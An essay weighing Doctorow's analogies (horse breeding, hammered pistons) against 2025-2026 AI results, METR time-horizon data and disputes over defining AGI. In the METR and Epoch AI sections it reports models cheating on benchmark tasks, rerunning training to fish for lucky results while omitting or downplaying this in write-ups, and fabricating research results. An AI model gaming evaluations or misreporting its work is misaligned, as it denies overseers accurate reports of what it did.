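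Breeding horses for speed won't produce a locomotive, or an animal as fast as one, because breeding can improve a horse's parts but can't replace them with different kinds of parts. A horse runs on muscle, its heart and lungs can deliver only so much oxygen, and its leg bones already sometimes break at racing speeds. For Doctorow's comparison to hold, machine learning must have a similar limit that improving existing methods can't remove.

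Carter (2020) objected in *AI and Human Workers*, a blog post written soon after the July column, that horse breeding is organic and engines are not, while today's programs and a future general AI would both be inorganic. The difference in material is not important in itself, but it suggests a better objection. An engine needs parts that no horse has, whereas nobody has shown that AGI needs parts that no neural network could have.

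One candidate for the missing part is data. People have written a limited amount of text, so a system that learns from text may run out of things to learn, as a breeder runs out of useful variants. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem, because the system produces new examples by trying things and getting a score. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human Go player without studying human games. Reinforcement learning works best when there is a clear score, as in Go, so the comparison with breeding may still hold for skills that are hard to score.

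Another candidate is the structure of the network. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous relation between inputs and outputs, over a limited range, to any desired accuracy. A horse's body has no such flexibility. The proof does not establish how big the network must be or whether training would find the right parameters, so there could still be a limit in practice.

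Long-term memory is perhaps the closest thing to a missing organ in a language model, since the model's parameters normally stay fixed while people are using it. But unlike a breeder, who can't attach a boiler to a horse, engineers can attach a memory to a model or change how it learns.

### How training differs from breeding

Training a neural network starts with a score, such as how much probability a language model gave to the word that actually came next. For every parameter, the computer works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the score. It then moves all the parameters a little in the better direction and repeats with new examples. This is called gradient descent.

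Breeders have nothing like this. They can't tell which genes to change, and must choose among the foals that happen to be born. A similar way to improve a network with a billion parameters would be to nudge them all at random. A typical random step would go only about 1/√1,000,000,000 (roughly 1/30,000) as far in the best direction as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it would make the network worse.

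This makes training much faster than breeding, but speed does not rule out a ceiling. Someone who runs up a hill reaches the top sooner than someone who wanders up it, but both stop at the same height. The efficiency of gradient descent is a good reply only to the objection that machine learning will be too slow.

More importantly, AI developers keep changing the hill by changing the network's structure, the data, the score, and the tools a model can use. Doctorow could answer that a smith who buys a lathe has stopped being a smith. That answer works for the 2025 version of his argument, which is about putting more words and chips into a word-guessing program, but not for the 2020 version, which covered improvements to machine learning in general. Reinforcement learning had been part of that field for decades. The 2025 version is easier to defend largely because it applies to less of what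 AI companies do.

Selection has also produced general intelligence, in humans. We descend from animals without brains through a long series of small changes that nobody directed, and natural selection is slower and cruder than horse breeding. So a process that repeatedly keeps whatever works can end in something very different from its starting point, given enough time and variation. The last common ancestor of horses and people was a small mammal that lived roughly 90 million years ago, and its descendants include the engineers who built locomotives.

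An AI system that is good at programming can help people build its successor, so if AGI does come from current systems, those systems may have helped invent some of the crucial steps. Horse breeding has no equivalent, because a fast horse can't help design a faster one.

The evolution argument also has weaknesses. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals, and nobody can reproduce a search on that scale. It also produced human-level intelligence only once that we know of. Even if such intelligence almost never evolves, we would still find ourselves on a planet where it did, because otherwise we would not exist. Evolution therefore shows that selection can lead to general intelligence, but we can infer very little from it about how likely that is or how many resources it takes.

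### Breeding as a reason for hope

People also use these comparisons to argue about whether AI can be made safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that building superintelligence would kill everyone, compare training to natural selection. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet people use contraception. By the same reasoning, an AI trained toward one goal may end up pursuing a different one.

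A hopeful reply is that training is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders control animals' living conditions and choose which behaviour to reward, and AI developers do the same with training data and scores. People have bred dogs to live with them for many thousands of years, and it has worked quite well. Dogs respond warmly to human faces, have lower stress hormone levels than wolves, and rarely attack anyone unprovoked.

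On this view, AI developers should do even better than dog breeders, because gradient descent is more precise than choosing which puppies to breed. Language models can also represent complicated ideas such as human welfare, while a dog's genes contain nothing like that concept. A model that can explain human welfare won't necessarily act on it. Post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model behaves, is partly an attempt to make it do so.

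The dog comparison is fairly weak evidence about superintelligence. Dogs turned out friendly when bred by people who were cleverer than them and controlled their food. We don't know how a much cleverer dog would treat people. The broiler chickens are also a warning, because breeders got the growth they selected for along with bad legs. An AI system may similarly improve at whatever its developers score and get worse at something they don't.

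A person can, without contradiction, use the comparison with breeding both to doubt that AGI is coming and to hope that it would be friendly. The first argument is about how far selection can take an animal, and the second is about how much control the breeder has along the way. The second argument is reassuring only if the first is wrong, though.

### Whether statistics can turn into understanding

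The best part of Doctorow's November 2020 column is about causes. If police records show 60 arrests in one neighbourhood and 20 in another, the first may have three times as much crime, or the same amount of crime and three times as many patrols. Both explanations fit the figures equally well, so no calculation using only those figures can show which is right. Data about which things occur together do not, in general, determine what would happen if someone intervened, a point that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have made mathematically precise.

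This is a real limit, but it applies to anyone who has only those figures, including people. The same is true of Doctorow's other examples. He says the anthropologist Clifford Geertz could not tell whether a man's wink was flirtation, aggression, a tic or dust in the eye, and could find out only by asking. A machine that could ask would be in the same position as Geertz. In another of Doctorow's examples, physicists had a theory but still failed to forecast coronavirus cases on a college campus because they had left out student parties.

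Language models also learn from more than correlations. Their training text includes reports of experiments and millions of explanations of why things happen. A model that can run a program, see it fail, change one line and run it again is intervening, so its data are no longer only observations. This removes Doctorow's particular reason for thinking that the model could not understand the program, though it doesn't prove that the model understands it in every sense of the word.

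Doctorow's later description of language models as word-guessing programs is a separate argument, which Miessler (2025) rejects outright in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*. Miessler admires Doctorow's account of how employers use machines to control workers, but thinks Doctorow doesn't understand what AI is and will leave people unprepared for losing their jobs. Miessler mostly asserts this and doesn't explain what is wrong with the description.

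The problem with this argument is that "guessing the next word" describes a model's output but not how the model produces it. A program could complete "347 × 286 =" with 99,242 because it had seen the problem before, but a program that consistently gets such problems right when they are new to it must be doing something equivalent to multiplying. Guessing the next word of a proof or a legal argument may require a great deal more. Doctorow may be right that a mind is not a word-guessing program with extra words, but that doesn't settle what a program would need to do internally to guess extremely well.

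Sympathetic readers accept much of his view but give the technology more credit than he does. The subtitle of *The Modern Mythology of AI*, Quillette's favourable review of the book, calls language models astonishing but denies that they are thinking about anything.

The slide from understanding to consciousness causes a different problem, because Doctorow also uses the comparison to dismiss the danger of AI. A machine does not need to be conscious to be dangerous, any more than a virus does. Doctorow should find this easy to accept. He presumably does not think corporations are conscious, yet in *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble* (2023) he approvingly cites the novelist Charlie Stross's idea that they are slow AIs, which keep doing the wrong thing even when the people nominally in charge try to steer them.

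### Hammered pistons and long tasks

Blacksmiths did hold up the development of engines. In the 1760s James Watt complained that the main obstacle to building his steam engine was always the smith-work, because steam leaked around badly fitting parts. John Wilkinson solved this in 1775 by building a mill for boring iron cylinders. Watt's partner Matthew Boulton reported that one cylinder, 50 inches across, was out by no more than the thickness of an old shilling. This fits Doctorow's claim very well, although he was writing about a later kind of engine.

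Small errors matter in AI because they accumulate over long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If something catches and fixes nine in ten errors, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance of success rises to about 90%.

| Share of errors caught and fixed | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
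|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

If a system makes uncorrected errors a tenth as often, it can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. As the error rate falls, the system can take on longer and longer tasks, but if the rate stops falling, long tasks stay out of reach even for a system that does short ones very well. Doctorow's piston argument amounts to a prediction that the rate will stop falling.

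Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has used the same arithmetic against language models. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun argues that each token has some chance, e, of making the answer wrong. If later tokens can never correct the error, the chance that the answer is still correct after n tokens is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. He concluded that this cannot be fixed without changing how the models work.

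The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of working and gets the right answer 90% of the time. Under LeCun's assumption, its chance of a fatal error at each token must be about one in 100,000. Either the model is that accurate, or it makes mistakes and corrects some of them. Models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems do visibly correct themselves, so correction is probably a large part of the explanation. Either way, an answer's length is not a reason to expect it to be wrong.

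It therefore matters who or what catches the errors, and in his 2025 speech Doctorow gave a good reason to doubt that people will. Airport screeners are very good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but bad at spotting the guns that government testers smuggle through, because people can't stay alert for things that rarely happen. People reviewing an AI system that is nearly always right have the same problem.

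This can cancel out improvements in the model. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time at each step, and an attentive reviewer catches 90% of its errors. One step in a thousand then contains an uncaught error. If the developers improve the system to 99.9% but the reviewer gets bored and stops catching anything, the rate of uncaught errors stays the same. When he told Salon, in *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), that AI errors are unavoidable, he was worried about military systems that choose targets too quickly for anyone to review them, and the argument is strongest there.

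Doctorow thinks that errors in AI-written code are especially hard to find because they look statistically like correct code. His example is a program that loads a library, a ready-made piece of software, under a plausible name that does not exist. Normally the program stops with an error message, so the mistake is easy to catch. It becomes dangerous if an attacker has created a library with that name, because then nothing seems wrong. The code may look right to a reader, but an automatic test runs the code, and boredom does not affect it.

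Metalworkers also learned to get precise results from imprecise hands. In the nineteenth century Joseph Whitworth promoted a method of making very flat metal plates using only hand scrapers and three rough plates. The worker rubs two plates together with a dye, which marks the high spots, and scrapes those off until the plates fit. The two plates may still be curved, because a bulging plate A fits a hollow plate B. But a third plate C that fits B must also bulge, so it won't fit A. Every pair fits, however the worker turns the plates, only if all three are flat.

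Nobody in this process can make a flat plate directly by hand, and there is no flat plate to copy at the start. The precision comes from repeatedly comparing the plates and correcting them. Hammering has a limit partly because the smith has no such test. Some uses of AI have one, as when a program must pass its tests or a computer checks a proof line by line. Others don't, such as giving advice on a marriage or judging whether a witness is lying, and the piston is a much better model of those. Whether adding a check counts as improving machine learning or abandoning it seems to me a question about words that won't matter to customers.

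### How Doctorow would know that he was wrong

In April 2026 Doctorow debated Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and expects AI to become superhuman soon. Bengio argued that even the possibility of superhuman AI makes it irresponsible not to prepare. Afterwards, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Doctorow compared this to Pascal's argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and we give up little by believing. He also asked how anyone pursuing AGI would know when they had lost the wager. By his count the industry had already spent $1.4 trillion, and he expected its leaders would always ask for more money.

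Bengio's argument resembles Pascal's wager only if the probability is tiny. Governments regularly spend money to prevent disasters that have a 1% chance of happening, and people don't usually call that Pascal's wager. So the disagreement is mostly about the probability, which Doctorow uses the mare and the locomotive to suggest is zero. The analogy can't show that unless we know that machine learning has a limit like the horse's, and Doctorow has not identified one.

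His question about when to stop is still a good one, and one possible answer follows from the piston version of his argument. If uncorrected errors per step stopped falling for several years, despite much more spending and several new training methods, that would be good evidence that machine learning is like hammering. Continued progress by AI systems in completing longer tasks with less help would be evidence against it. The claim about understanding is much harder to test this way, because a sceptic can always describe a new success as better guessing.

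Doctorow still holds both claims. In September 2026 he published a post titled *LLMs are real, AI is fake*. A month later, according to Harvard Gazette's *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (2026), he described moments of awe at what the newest models can do, but still doubted that AI would improve people's lives or justify its cost.

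## What AI systems have learned to do since the comparisons were made

No single result can refute the claim that there is no path from current methods to AGI, because the claim comes with no date or measurement. But the reasons people give for it imply predictions we can check. If machine learning only picks up which things tend to occur together, it should fail at problems whose answers nobody has written down. If its mistakes are like a blacksmith's, they should stop getting rarer, and AI systems should remain unable to do long tasks and unreliable at short ones. And if AGI needs a completely different method, today's systems should be little help in inventing it.

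Results from 2025 and 2026 contradict the sceptics' expectations about new problems and mostly contradict their expectations about long tasks. The sceptics have a better case on reliability and invention.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Famous open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a system can go beyond its training text, since the text can't contain the answer. One such problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 1934 Jean Leray showed that if a fluid's motion starts out smooth, it stays smooth for at least a short time. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains that it remained unknown whether the motion stays smooth forever or whether the equations allow part of the fluid to become infinitely fast at some moment.

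In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. In its example, an outside force sets a fluid at rest moving. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis, and the core gets smaller and faster without limit while the total energy stays finite. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* notes that the force has to be smooth, because an infinite push would break the equations without proving anything about fluids.

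About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. That is about a century of uninterrupted work by one agent. Another model then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives the proof's length as about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its main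 library certified the proof as correct on 21 November.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he does not yet fully understand the parts it supplied. Alpöge therefore chose the approach, and Claude did some of the hardest work. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, so nearly all of the original length was unnecessary.

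These results make it hard to defend the idea that such systems can only recombine answers they have seen. They are weaker evidence of general intelligence, because failed attempts do less harm in mathematics than in most fields. A system can try thousands of bad ideas and use Lean to confirm when it has found a good one.

### Tasks that take a person days

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It gives the same tasks to a model, fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon.

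*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the time horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although the true figure for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere between 5 and 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If uncorrected errors had stopped getting rarer, as Doctorow's comparison with hammered pistons implies, the time horizon would have stopped growing.

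Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to an earlier version of METR's chart, arguing that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliable performance. As a rough calculation, if fatal mistakes are equally likely in every hour of work, a system that finishes 27-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

| Required chance of success | Longest task the system can manage |
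|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

A manager who needs work to be right 99% of the time would get much less out of this system than the headline number suggests. But halving the error rate would double every length in the table. Marcus's objection is therefore more about when AI systems will be able to do long tasks reliably than about whether they will.

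The scores also depend on what counts as success. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if METR counted it as success, and METR trusted neither figure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's original benchmark includes only tasks a computer can score, which excludes many jobs that involve vague goals or judgement, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

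OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks from its researchers' actual work on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs finished models.

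By these figures, agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's number. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that real work is much messier than benchmarks and that the gap between them is growing. He is probably right about the messiness, but the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they did on tasks half as long in March. Even in messy work, then, the length of task they could handle at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months.

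### Reliability on easy questions

A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may still get simple things wrong. R&D World reports that in the spring of 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the technology "very jagged", saying it was superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones. Marcus's examples of such errors include models that could not label the parts of an elephant and models that produced five hands when asked for three. He thinks the problem is structural, because these systems often go wrong on things unlike their training data.

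Good average scores can hide this weakness. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, cites medical research from 2025 in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable when the data changed slightly. A model that can answer without the key information is presumably relying on something else, perhaps patterns in the test questions that a real patient may not fit.

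These examples don't show how often models fail, or whether simple mistakes are getting rarer. METR's rising time horizons suggest that they are, at least in software, because a system that kept making basic errors could not finish a day's work. There is less evidence outside software, so Doctorow's claim that the errors will persist is harder to rule out there.

### Inventing a new method

If AGI requires a method that nobody has thought of yet, it matters whether AI systems can invent one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. The group chose a recent training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It gave two models that had never seen SDPO 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked them to find a new technique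 that improved on a strong existing one.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain that SDPO's human inventors had achieved, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Sol's figure rises to 35% under a more generous scoring that ignores how much its method slowed training. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from older methods it had already learned.

Both models also exaggerated their results. Training runs vary by chance, so the best of many nearly identical runs will look better than a typical one even if the new method does nothing. The models exploited this by rerunning their training. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

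Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did not fully match SDPO, even though their training data probably included descriptions of it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. Still, this was a single technique, and AI companies already had stronger models that they had not released.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

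AI systems are more useful to researchers as assistants. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, another METR study found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speedup to AI, with people still in charge of the research.

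Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they are right, their productivity has risen far more than the pace of progress, perhaps because they spend much of their time waiting for experiments. But they may be overestimating how much the model helps them. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

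### How developers made this progress

Developers start by training a network to predict text. Scaling up this training gave models a broad range of abilities, including translation and simple programming, that nobody had trained separately. Other changes also contributed to progress. Epoch AI finds that several measures of AI ability began to improve faster around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models.

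A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, roughly as follows. They give the model a problem with a checkable answer and let it make many attempts. A program scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. After many problems, the model more often uses methods that lead to right answers, such as splitting a problem into parts or going back to look for mistakes.

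Writing out the working also lets the model do more computation. A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it produces, however hard the question, so if it writes 10,000 tokens before answering, it can do about 10,000 times as much calculation as if it answered in one token. It can use its intermediate results because they are part of the text it is reading.

Tools help in a different way, by letting a model test its work. An agent can run a program it has written and read the error messages, or use Lean to check its proof.

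This makes it practical to try the same problem many times. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Without a way to check the answers, the attempts are nearly useless, because nobody knows which answer to believe.

AI has advanced much further in mathematics than in judging philosophical arguments, partly because mathematical answers are easier to check. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as arguing that AI models went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever developers could check answers and give them thousands of rounds of practice. Patel expects the same to happen in AI research, because people can check its results too.

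The Epoch AI experiment is a reason to doubt that it will happen as quickly. Lean can check a proof with certainty, usually using little compute. Testing a new training method takes many hours of GPU time and gives a noisy answer, so a model can make fewer attempts and may mistake a lucky result for a real improvement. Better experimental habits would reduce this problem, but the experiments would still need GPU time.

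### Sublime's case against neural networks

In *The AI Race* (2024), Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist in Paris, argues that neural networks of any size are a poor basis for AGI. An AI conference reprinted the abstract in 2025, but he wrote the paper in 2023, so he was describing systems of the GPT-4 generation. Unlike the analogies, his argument names particular limits, and we can check whether those limits still hold.

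Sublime argues that a network's input and output layers are fixed, and that changing them means training again from scratch. He concludes that it is "absolutely impossible" for such a system to connect to things its designers did not intend. The format of the input and output is usually fixed, but this matters little when the format is text, because text can be a command that another program carries out. The Indian Express refers to several hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous AI agents. Developers have also added image processing to already trained language models without retraining them from scratch.

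Sublime also argues that training needs a differentiable score, meaning one that changes smoothly when the network's output changes slightly. Many worthwhile goals, such as winning a game, are not like this. But reinforcement learning gets around the problem. If R is the score of an answer and p is the probability that the model gave to that answer, the direction that most improves the average score is

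∇E[R] = E[R ∇log p]

Here E means the average over the model's possible answers and ∇ means the rate of change as the parameters change. The formula requires p to vary smoothly, which it does in a neural network, but R is just a multiplier, so it can be a simple pass or fail. AlphaGo Zero, which Sublime discusses at length, learned from wins and losses. Training still needs some score, and a good one remains hard to write for tasks such as choosing a research question.

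His most ambitious argument is that repeated training can't lead to an intelligence explosion, because the gains from each round must eventually shrink toward zero if the network is fixed. This doesn't show that progress stops, since shrinking gains can still add up to a total that grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does. Even if progress does stop, it may stop above human level, as it did in Go. Developers also don't keep the network fixed.

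Two other claims look weaker now. Sublime wrote that hard rules have no place in this kind of learning, and took the existence of separate systems for games, images and conversation as proof that none of them was general. The networks still don't follow hard rules, but they now write programs and Lean proofs, which do. A single model can also write software, prove theorems and answer questions about photographs.

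His warnings about reliability have held up much better. He described chatbots that invented scientific references, and he thought the danger came from AI's shortcomings and people's misuse of it, not from its intelligence. According to Buntz, OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that GPT-5.6 had sometimes fabricated research results.

In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues similarly, but on more theoretical grounds, that AGI can't emerge from current neural networks at any scale, partly because they can't reorganise their own structure. Bui also thinks the theorem that a large network can approximate any continuous relation is about the wrong level of abstraction. The second point is fair, but the first is less of an obstacle than it appears, because a group of agents can divide up work and write new programs as it goes, even though no agent's network changes.

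### Did the path continue, or did the method change?

This progress could mean that Dreyfus and Doctorow were wrong about how far the existing approach could go. Developers kept improving machine learning, and it went on to solve problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. It could also mean that the old method did reach its limit, and developers got further only because they changed it. Marcus favours something like the second view. He credits much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and the software around the models, and calls it a vindication of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules.

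Marcus is right that rule-following programs matter, since the mathematical results depended on proof checking. But Lean can only accept or reject a proof that somebody gives it. It had existed for more than a decade without producing anything like these results, and a neural network from 2020 would have achieved little with it. The main change was that neural networks became able to write proofs worth checking.

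Reinforcement learning is a better candidate for a change of method. GPT-3 learned almost entirely by predicting text, while today's models also learn from the results of their own attempts. This could count as a change from the word-guessing programs in Doctorow's 2025 claim, but it is still machine learning, which his 2020 claim covered in general.

People who defend the comparisons by saying that the method changed need to say in advance which changes would count as a new method. If every successful change counts, no result could show that the old method was enough. The comparisons also don't fit very well with how the change happened, because developers added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools to language models that already worked. The text prediction that Doctorow dismissed was the starting point, so it was a step toward the later systems even if it could not have produced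 the same results alone.

The same process may not lead all the way to AGI. If there is a real limit, it is most likely in the abilities that have improved least. If lasting memory and judgement about open-ended questions improve through more of the training developers already do, Dreyfus's gap will look less real. If they stay much the same for years while everything else improves, he will seem to have been right that there was a gap but wrong about where it was.

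### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Some people think this question is out of date because AGI already exists. Chen and colleagues argued this in an essay in *Nature* in early 2026, citing, among other evidence, that AI systems had passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written messages.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. The term originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. High scores on particular tests are weak evidence of that, because companies can train models on very similar questions. Much simpler chatbots have also reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting the judges' gullibility.

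They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often became less confident or declined to judge, while the models still tended to give a confident answer.

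The news experiment is the more persuasive of the two, because it shows a difference in behaviour that would matter to users. Most definitions of AGI don't require a system to work like a person, so a difference in process counts against AGI only if it causes the system to fail somewhere, as the pigeons would on a harder task. The exaggerated write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment suggest that newer models still present weak evidence too confidently.

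Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite 2023 studies finding that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, and an estimate that it would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. The 2023 studies predate reasoning models, so they are weak evidence about today's systems, although the economy may still take a long time to change.

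Company leaders have been less careful about what they mean by AGI. Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI, with uneven abilities, within a couple of years, according to R&D World. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had already arrived, but he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero. Musser reports that in September OpenAI said AGI might have arrived or become imminent with the release of Astra.

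Researchers who have thought about AGI for much longer also disagree. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived with the first large language models, because learning to predict language requires so much knowledge of the world that people can then ask the model to do almost anything. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. He may be right about his own work, but many mathematicians could not say the same after the autumn's proofs.

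Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet and would learn better than we do from much less. The Navier–Stokes proof illustrates how far AI systems remain from this standard. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or very roughly 100 billion words, which would take a person more than 700 years to read at a normal speed without stopping.

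## Whether any intelligence is general

When Bach complains that AI systems have to read the whole internet, he is comparing them with people, who learn from far less. Most people who argue about AGI make a similar comparison and assume that people, at least, are generally intelligent. Yann LeCun thinks this assumption is mistaken. He argues that if even humans are specialists, "general intelligence" describes nothing, and researchers should aim for machines that specialise very well. Part of the case rests on a mathematical theorem, which supports much less than people tend to claim.

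### The case that people are specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and others, makes the argument in full. It says that evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world, and that we mistake our own range of abilities for the whole range because we don't notice most of the tasks we can't do.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player in history. They conclude that he is good at chess only by the standards of a species that is bad at it. He would lose badly to a computer, and writing a program that beats him isn't very difficult. His highest official rating was 2882, while the strongest chess programs are rated about 3,600 on lists that compare programs with each other. The two scales match only roughly, but with a gap that size Carlsen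 could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games.

They use Carlsen to argue against the idea that people are general because they can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. He has specialised in chess about as far as a person can, but a cheap program still plays far better than he does.

They then put the popular definitions of AGI through three tests. A definition must describe something possible, not contradict itself, and let people measure progress toward it. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a well-educated adult, which fails the consistency test because an adult isn't general. The definition in OpenAI's charter fails twice, because economically valuable work is only part of what an intelligence could do, and because testers would have to keep adding jobs to their list forever. Definitions that cover every possible task fail because no finite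 machine could do them all.

As a replacement they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do and can learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, and from world models, learned simulations that let a system predict the results of its actions. They also repeat LeCun's objection that language models' errors compound. LeCun has a commercial interest in world models. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he left Meta to found a company that builds them.

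The complaint about consistency is mostly about the word "general," which usually means broad, not unlimited. A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat animals. An educated adult's abilities are broad compared with a chess program's. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because the belief that people are general has led researchers to define success as copying people. That worry is fair for some definitions of AGI, but not for the one in OpenAI's charter.

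SAI also does poorly on their own three tests. It has to be able to learn everything people can do and more, so it is a broader goal than most of the definitions they reject as too broad. Measuring how fast a system learns still requires a list of tasks, and they don't say what makes a task useful enough to count. Given time to train, a system that met their definition would also meet the educated-adult standard. So SAI looks more like a demanding version of AGI, with learning speed in place of finished skill, than an alternative to it.

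### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for thinking that true generality is impossible. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. If a method beats blind guessing on some problems, it must do worse than blind guessing, on average, on the rest.

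A tiny case shows why. Suppose there are three points in a row, each hiding a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1 without testing any point twice. There are eight possible arrangements:

000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111

Suppose all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whichever point the searcher tests first, four arrangements have a 1 there. If the searcher finds a 0, four arrangements remain, and two of those have a 1 at whichever point comes next. The chance of finding a 1 within two tries is therefore 4/8 + 2/8 = 3/4 for every method, because the first result gives no information about the other two points.

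If the values never decrease from left to right, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain, and where to look now matters.

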